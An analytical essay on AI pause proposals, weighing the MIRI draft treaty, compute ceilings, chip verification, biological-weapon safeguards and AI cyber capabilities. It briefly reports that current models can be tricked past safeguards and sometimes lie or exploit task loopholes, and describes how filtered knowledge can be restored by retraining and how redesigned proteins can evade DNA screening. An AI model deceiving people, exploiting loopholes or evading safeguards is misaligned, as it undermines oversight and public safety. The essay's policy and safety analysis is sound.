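The treaty's weakest provision covers surprise inspections of suspected secret sites. These inspections require the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies or threaten force.

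### Why its drafters think narrower rules fail

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is usually not the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They also think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, war or mass unemployment. Their case rests mainly on the risk of losing control of AI systems, particularly ones that could permanently disempower people.

They would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than the computation used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so such a limit might come too late. They therefore use computation as a stand-in.

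The evidence for unpredictability is good, but it doesn't show where to put the ceiling. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Their ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> is a judgement about how much caution that uncertainty calls for. They chose it because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms and wanted a margin in case algorithms improve.

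Unpredictability also doesn't rule out testing a model during training. In its supervised band, the draft treaty lets inspectors examine a half-trained model and pause the run if its abilities look worrying. A regulator could do the same with larger runs. To reject this, Scher and colleagues need the further premise that a dangerous model is very hard to contain once it exists, even if only partly trained.

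Barnett (2026) argues for that premise in *The Closing Window*. A single cluster of a few chips can run a frontier model, however many chips it took to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. A company ordered to delete a dangerous model might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

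This argument is stronger on trust between rival states than on the danger itself. A deleted model harms nobody, even if nobody can prove it was deleted. Security rules and criminal penalties might be enough within one country, but a state that suspects its rival kept a copy has a reason to race to develop AI.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also very wide, covering any model that someone could modify to help substantially in building a dangerous successor. The wider the category, the earlier governments have to stop and the harder it is to show that today's models fall outside it. Barnett assumes that they do, but Scher and colleagues were more guarded in 2025, writing that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If systems are now capable enough, the treaty would have to control how people run models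 as well as how they train them, which Barnett and Scher and colleagues all expect to be harder and more invasive.

The drafters' remaining argument is that general ability serves many pathways at once. They reply to the resilience strategy that AI is "overwhelmingly likely" to produce at least one technology that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this may seem plausible. If AI led to 20 powerful technologies and each had an independent 5% chance of being too difficult to defend against, the chance of at least one such technology would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. At 1% each, it would be about 18%. Nobody knows the true figures, so "overwhelmingly likely" is a judgement. In the earlier risk formula, it means that *u*, the risk from unidentified pathways, is large.

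The most important premise is that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues have evidence about current models. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick these models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The claim that harder problems will also go unsolved is an extrapolation from this evidence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of AI researchers, 38%, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

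### Why limits on chips do not hold by themselves

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* calculations today will take *C*/3<sup>t</sup> after *t* years. A training run at a fixed cap will then match a run today that uses 3<sup>t</sup> times as much computation, which is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times as much after five years.

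| Years from now | What a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling is worth in today's terms | Calculations needed to match today's 10<sup>24</sup> run | Cluster that can do the work of 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 H100s |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.07 H100s |

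After a little over four years, developers could match today's largest permitted run without having to report it. To keep the limits as effective as they are now, governments would have to cut every one to a third of its level each year. After about two and a half years of such cuts, the limit on unregistered clusters would be less than one H100. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They conclude that a lasting halt must also restrict research.

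The threefold rate is an estimate at the low end of the range Barnett cites, which runs from three to 60 times per year. At 60 times per year, the unreported run would match today's ceiling in just over a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

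But these estimates come from a period when developers were spending heavily on experiments and ever larger training runs. A halt would end much of this work, so progress would probably slow even without a research ban. The calculation shows that a fixed cap erodes, but not how quickly this would happen under a treaty. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require governments to place some limits on research. That seems too strict if the rate of progress is threefold and about right if it is sixtyfold.

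The research ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear secrecy, under which information about weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. But thousands of people already know how to train capable models, and an alternative method might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If AI systems start doing the research, interviews with human researchers would reveal much less.

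The ceiling also does not limit gains from letting a finished model compute for longer, although anyone doing this on a large scale would probably need chips in a monitored facility. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effect on governance depends on whether developers use this extra computation to serve customers or inside the lab as part of training. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so the ceiling would apply to it.

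### Keeping the option to stop

*The Closing Window* is mainly about whether governments that decide to stop later will still be able to. Barnett lists developments that could prevent them from doing so, such as chips spreading to too many places, society coming to depend on AI, or a war between the United States and China. He considers some of these reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. Algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

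He recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chipmaking equipment in a small number of countries, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would stop development, so people who reject the necessity claim can support them. They would still have drawbacks, because new chips would carry location trackers that their owners couldn't turn off, and small buyers might have to rent computing power instead of owning it.

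Barnett warns that governments may lose the option to halt development if they let anyone develop even one catastrophically dangerous system, and that they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Taken strictly, this means that governments can keep that option only by halting. He doesn't go that far, so governments that adopted his recommendations would still have to decide how much further development to risk.

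### Is a ban easier to enforce than regulation?

AI researcher David Krueger argues that a halt would be easier to enforce than safety tests or limits on use, though many people propose those alternatives because they expect the opposite. If a treaty allows some AI development, inspectors have to distinguish authorised from unauthorised computation, and governments have to keep agreeing on what to authorise. A country that abandons the treaty also has the chips and models ready. If nobody had the infrastructure, a violator would need years to rebuild it, which would give other countries time to negotiate.

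Krueger sets aside whether governments would agree to a ban. One reader objected that obeying a treaty is a political decision too, so Krueger can't ignore politics when governments adopt a ban but count it when they have to follow regulations. Krueger replied that he was imagining he could choose a policy but not control how people behave afterwards. That seems a fair way to compare policies. The same reader pointed out that someone can think regulation is harder to enforce and still prefer it because it preserves more of AI's benefits. I think this objection succeeds, because Krueger's argument is about the risk left under each policy, and the choice between them also depends on what each would make us give up.

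Another reader supported him, saying that governments have found it easier to ban nuclear and chemical weapons than to regulate their number or type. The record is more mixed. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to retire more than 4,000 warheads. Hundreds of inspections took place in the first few years.

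Krueger's argument also counts against the MIRI draft. He has in mind a treaty that dismantles the AI chip supply chain, whereas Scher and colleagues would leave chips and data centres in place. On their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. A government that expelled the inspectors might finish before anyone had agreed on sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that a government starting without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more. They keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on monitoring and the threat of force to deter cheating. A similar objection appears in a reply to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable*, which argues that inspectors would have a harder job if people could still run existing models.

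### Chips that can run models but not train them

Chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them might make it possible to keep the benefits of existing models without leaving every data centre ready to train new ones. An October 2026 working paper by Fithian, Holliday and others discusses such chips.

Such chips are plausible because training and running a model make different demands on hardware. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, training proceeds in steps, and every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Running a finished model requires much less communication. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting chips with slow cables. A government could quickly replace the cables, but a limit built into the chip would be much harder to remove. If a government had only chips with built-in limits, it would need to make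 or smuggle others before starting a large training run.

This proposal would not deal with the ordinary chips that already exist, which governments would have to monitor or replace. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between chips, and Barnett expects this to make small, scattered clusters more useful. A chip that can't train can still run a dangerous model, including one that does AI research, so the proposal helps only while existing models are safe to run.

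For ordinary chips, inspectors would need to verify that a data centre was only running models, not training them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three ways to make a secret training run impractical, any one of which might be enough. The operator could prove that declared work accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. Alternatively, inspectors could repeat the calculations and compare the outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The essay reports no known prototype that meets any of these standards. Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. At first, it would depend on inspectors having continuous physical access and on owners switching off any chips that nobody could verify.

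### Surveillance, cheating and lost benefits

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

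Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrower rules, but that AI companies blocked them for years, so a "more blunt intervention" is now necessary. This is a claim about politics, and he didn't argue that narrower rules can't work. One difficulty is that companies that could block modest rules will fight a pause much harder. He answered that the American midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI. If so, legislators may now be able to pass the narrower rules too.

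Whether Hodak is right depends largely on the research ban. In the first years of the MIRI treaty, inspectors would concentrate on data centres and a few thousand specialists. The specialists would find this intrusive, since they would have to accept interviews and monitoring of their employment, but most people would not notice it, because very few own 16 H100s. If algorithms kept improving, though, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary computers, and Hodak's description would then be fair.

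Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and control might rest with as few as one to ten people. This reply is in tension with their main argument, which is based on the premise that nobody yet knows how to build one. It works better as an answer to people who think alignment will be easy.

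The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China. A university in Brazil that wanted to carry out a medium-sized training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. The technical body could create exemptions for medicine and other safe uses, but the two countries could veto those too.

Cheating is easier on a small scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in 12 days, but would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. After five years of threefold annual improvement, the same cluster could match that larger run in about five days. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether every policy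 has a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police.

Large-scale defection depends mostly on governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in or suppress almost everyone else once leaders understand the danger. There is evidence that chips and supply chains are concentrated enough to monitor, but the prediction about leaders is a judgement. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

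The lost benefits are the least developed part of the case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they don't estimate the size of either. Hendrycks tried to play down the loss by saying that most frontier companies have very few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none. Those numbers cover only the companies' own healthcare work. Better general models could still speed up medical research by other people, and a halt of several decades would delay any such gains.

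### What a pause would be for

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked what people would use a pause for. Scher and colleagues would use the time mainly for alignment research. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the field had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume cautiously in a single project under worldwide monitoring. They also want time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

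It is uncertain how much of the alignment research could continue. Researchers would have the existing models, could retrain them within limits, and might get exemptions for safety evaluations. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, and the coalition would have to decide whether to allow such methods. If the hardest problems appear only in more advanced systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, researchers may not be able to study them properly during the halt. Experts could then disagree for decades about whether their methods would work on those systems, because nobody would be allowed to build one to test them.

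Some AI companies hope to automate alignment research. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think it could work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because AI systems weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. This too is a judgement, since nobody has tried automating alignment research with the systems in question.

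Hendrycks's answer was more modest. During his pause, companies would make their existing models more reliable and secure, block the tricks that get round safeguards, and help repair critical infrastructure. They could start immediately, and outsiders could measure the results. The work would also make targeted measures more effective. The pause could end once those measures had improved enough to make it unnecessary, which would be much easier to check than whether an unbuilt superintelligence would be safe.

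## Biological weapons: can one pathway be closed?

A biological attack would take roughly five steps: having an idea of what to make, learning how, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result. A model can supply ideas and knowledge and coach someone through the laboratory work, but obtaining materials and releasing the result are physical acts that other people may notice. This makes the biological pathway a fairly favourable case for targeted measures. It is also a serious one, since RAND's researchers thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone.

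| Measure | Step it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from training data | Knowledge | The user may supply the material instead |
| Refusing or blocking requests | Knowledge and laboratory work | Works only while the developer controls the model |
| Vetting users | Knowledge and laboratory work | Trusted insiders |
| Screening DNA orders | Materials | Suppliers that don't screen, and designs unlike anything known |
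| Public-health defence | Release | Slow and expensive to build |

The attacker in these scenarios is a person. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project by itself.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help untrained people with real laboratory work. The study randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that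 together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy research. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better at some intermediate stages. For instance, 68.8% of them kept human cells growing, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all.

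Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the study would have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three. The trial is decent evidence that the models of 2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

Knowing why the models helped so little makes it easier to predict what newer ones will do. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some techniques best by watching them. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models will presumably give wrong advice less often, but they may do little for someone who can't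 keep a culture sterile.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some respects. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and they worked with models that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

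### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

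As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It took the same kind of precaution in May 2025, when, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recalls, it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it "could not rule out" such help. Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, and people using it still mostly failed, even without the classifiers. A CB-1 label means that the developer can't rule out the danger, which is a good reason for safeguards but a poor basis for estimating how many novices would succeed.

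Anthropic judges that none of these models reaches CB-2, but it has become less sure. According to a copy of its *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic found the judgment "much less clear" than before for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures and kept returning to the same design. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these mistakes, which fits the novices' poor results.

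Another Anthropic exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is uncomfortably close to the substitution described in CB-2, although the exercise was defensive, produced only plans and involved only five teams.

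Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Anthropic gave outside researchers access to test the model's autonomy but disclosed no equivalent access for biology. The company also writes the threshold, and has changed its wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which sounds easier to reach than the current standard of replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

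Automated tests don't settle the matter either. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged about 0.22. But mid-2025 models also beat experts on biology benchmarks, and novices who used them still failed. Anthropic plans to retire another test, in which models design DNA that might evade screening, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. These automated tests are weak evidence of what a person could do with the model, and the exercises with human participants that provide better evidence are slow and small.

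### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A simple first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics. In one version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the training text. In another, a second program checked the flagged documents in part of the data and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

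The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on open-ended questions that stand in for knowledge about biological threats. The researchers found no loss of ability in other subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards that developers add after training.

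But 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more, and they suggest that obtaining suitable text would be harder. Filtering also does nothing when a user gives the model a document containing the answer. Scrambling the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects helped with that, but no defence worked when someone both retrained the model and gave it such documents.

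These are test models that cannot compete even with others of their size, and the researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed. The researchers also think filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A developer therefore can't expect to filter out a tendency to deceive as it might filter out virology.

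Filtering hinders medical research, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without that knowledge and give only trusted users access to a separate database. Anthropic relaxes its biology filters for people and organisations it has vetted. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the filters and has a rapid-response process for when someone does. It believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe low, "but still not negligible".

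### Checking orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. A laboratory that wants a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. The company first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a recent paper, describes how these two checks complement each other. Screening software is good at detecting ordinary dangerous sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the American standards agency NIST sent tool developers a test set without the answers, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences.

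AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues that later appeared in Science, tested whether screening software could detect such variants. The team produced about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and found that not every tool could reliably detect them. After developers patched the software, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

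All of this took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The 97% figure also doesn't mean that 3% of attackers would succeed, because an attacker needs more than a gene. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. That is reassuring about the present, but it also means the screening has hardly been tested against real attackers.

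In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could evade the patched tools by ordering a design in short pieces. Two of the four tools still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), the length that American guidance called for screeners to handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Several of the researchers work for the companies whose products they tested, and they share the sensitive data only on request. Still, the study shows that engineers repaired a safeguard that had failed, and that the repair held up in a harder test.

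The repair may not last. All four tools look for a resemblance to something known, so they would fail if design software could produce working proteins that resemble almost nothing known. Current software seems largely unable to do this. Researchers have begun to build screens that predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

The more ordinary problem is coverage, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Screening began in 2009 as a voluntary industry standard, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled pathogens. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have since put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and *Science* reported that they had won "tempered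 praise" from biosecurity experts.

### After a release

Public-health defence reduces the harm from an attack when prevention fails. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines it with prevention and with attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. A government that expects to be identified has a reason not to attack, but that reason hardly applies to a person who expects to die.

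Britain has started to fund some of this through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in computing power, access to models and technical help, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab would also be useful against natural epidemics and against accidents caused by careless hobbyists, which refusing terrorists' requests does not prevent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that accidents deserve more attention because AI will allow more people to attempt ambitious experiments, some of them in laboratories with poor safety practices.

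The lab's plans rely on frontier models, so a halt meant to prevent biological attacks could also slow the defence against them.

### Stopping one line of biological research

Biologists have some experience with narrow stops. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, a kind of gain-of-function research. Vaccine work and monitoring of natural viruses could continue. The rule depended on an experiment's likely results, so officials had to predict them. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency later made exceptions for ten of them. The government lifted the pause that December and began reviewing such experiments case by case.

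In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, a deadline they missed.

Virology continued through both pauses, so a government can stop one line of work without closing the field. It is much harder to tell whether the pauses made anyone safer, because they applied only to federally funded researchers and nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented. The exceptions suggest that even a narrow stop blocks useful work when its scope depends on a forecast. The MIRI treaty limits computation instead of abilities for the same reason.

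Mirror life is a clearer example. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in Science in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it. Some of these scientists had been working towards making one. They asked researchers to stop pursuing that goal and funders not to support it, while allowing research on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, to continue.

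Adamala and her colleagues argued for a version of the necessity claim. They concluded that human error or deliberate misuse could defeat narrower measures, including ways of containing the bacteria. They also published a long technical report so that other scientists could check their reasoning.

Conditions for restraint on mirror bacteria were unusually favourable. A mirror bacterium was estimated to be at least a decade away, no profitable product depended on it, and a laboratory would have to make one deliberately. Nobody has yet been close enough to making one for restraint to mean giving up much. Even so, scientists have since argued over whether to stop earlier, at a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would make mirror proteins in quantity. Frontier AI, by contrast, is already a commercial product, and its dangerous abilities arrive together with the useful ones. The nearest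 equivalent in AI would be a rule against training specialised biology models on data from dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates genomes, voluntarily did something similar by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

### Would a halt do better?

The necessity claim looks weak for an attacker with little training. Several measures act at different steps, and two of them, DNA screening and public-health defence, don't depend on AI companies. They would also be needed during a halt, because models that Anthropic already treats as reaching CB-1 would stay in use.

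A halt aimed at the largest general models might miss some of the most relevant AI. In September 2025 researchers published the first working virus genomes designed entirely by AI, using specialised genome models. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and screening could detect them because they still resembled natural ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model with good biological data can do this kind of work. Hendrycks would explicitly exempt narrow scientific models from his pause. Closing this part of the pathway requires a rule about biological data and design tools, whether or not frontier development stops.

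Skilled attackers are harder to stop. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with nine layers of defence, which concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred. The share of the risk that the measures remove, *e* in the earlier formula, therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocked requests and DNA screening each independently stop 80% of untrained attackers, so that together they stop 96%. If those attackers can get the same advice from an open model, they face only the screening, and the figure falls to 80%. Both measures may fail to stop a state laboratory that has its own virologists and makes its own DNA.

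Such a laboratory could try without AI, so a halt wouldn't stop it either. But a halt could prevent future models from reaching CB-2 and giving many more teams the skill that only a few people have now. This is the best biological argument for the wider policy. To prove that a halt is necessary, its supporters would have to show that a narrower rule can't do the same. One such rule would let developers train more capable models but require them to filter the data, vet anyone who wants help with advanced biology and keep the weights secure.

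That rule is most likely to fail for open-weight models. Open models trail closed ones by months, so if a closed model reaches CB-2, an open one may follow before governments have prepared. Filtering is the only one of the rule's safeguards that would carry over to an open model, and the evidence from O'Brien and colleagues that it makes misuse harder comes only from small models. But a government could forbid publishing the weights of models that test above a set level of biological ability and leave the rest of AI development alone. This would severely restrict open models and would need international agreement, as a halt would, but it would restrict AI development much less than a halt.

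The rule would also need a reliable way to tell when a model is close to the line, and the evidence on this is poor. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Anthropic's current judgment relies on a handful of experts. If test results keep arriving a model generation late, a regulator may learn that a model has reached CB-2 only after people have begun to use it. Delaying each release until outside specialists have tested the model and someone has repeated the laboratory trial, with skilled participants as well as novices, would address this. If developers refused the delay, or if models improved so fast that no trial could finish in time, supporters of a halt would have a much stronger case on biology than they have now.

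## Cyberattacks and the comparison with computer security

Computer networks have faced real attackers for decades, whereas biological safeguards have hardly faced any. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the Internet. At the time, the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies. According to GAO's investigation for Congress, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them within hours. It got in through careless password handling and two flaws in widely used software.

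University computer staff worked out how the worm spread and shared repairs with each other. Most sites had removed it after two days, although Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, writes that the disruption lasted "many days". Once a site had repaired the flaws, the worm could not use them to return. The worm wasted much staff and computer time but apparently did no permanent damage. That was partly luck, because GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it very destructive.

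Officials and specialists met six days after the release. They called for a coordination centre where people who ran computers could report problems and get solutions, as Castro records in *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*. Government agencies soon set up such emergency response centres. Nobody proposed to give up networking. By the time GAO reported in June 1989, the number of connected computers had tripled in two years, and the government was planning a faster, more extensive network.

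The repairs were uneven, though. GAO describes later break-ins through a known flaw. In one case the vendor had not supplied a fix, and in another the site had received the fix but not installed it.

### A method built on repair

The modern method has the same basic parts. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a patch (a repair) and sends it to users. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first. The secrecy gives users time to install the patch, and the deadline pressures the maker to write one.

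Patches never cover everything, so organisations also use layered defence. They limit what each account can reach, ask for a second proof of identity at login, and keep records that would reveal an intruder. An attacker who gets through one layer meets another. When all the layers fail, an incident response team isolates the affected machines, removes the intruder, restores data from backups, and warns others.

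This method works under three conditions. The damage must be recoverable, because defenders learn much of what they know from successful attacks. Engineers must be able to find and fix the fault. And defenders need time between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread use by attackers. In the worm's case, the first two conditions held but the third largely didn't. The worm reached thousands of machines before anyone had a fix, and the network survived because the damage was mild.

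### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to large technology and security companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

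The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its main test is a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten.

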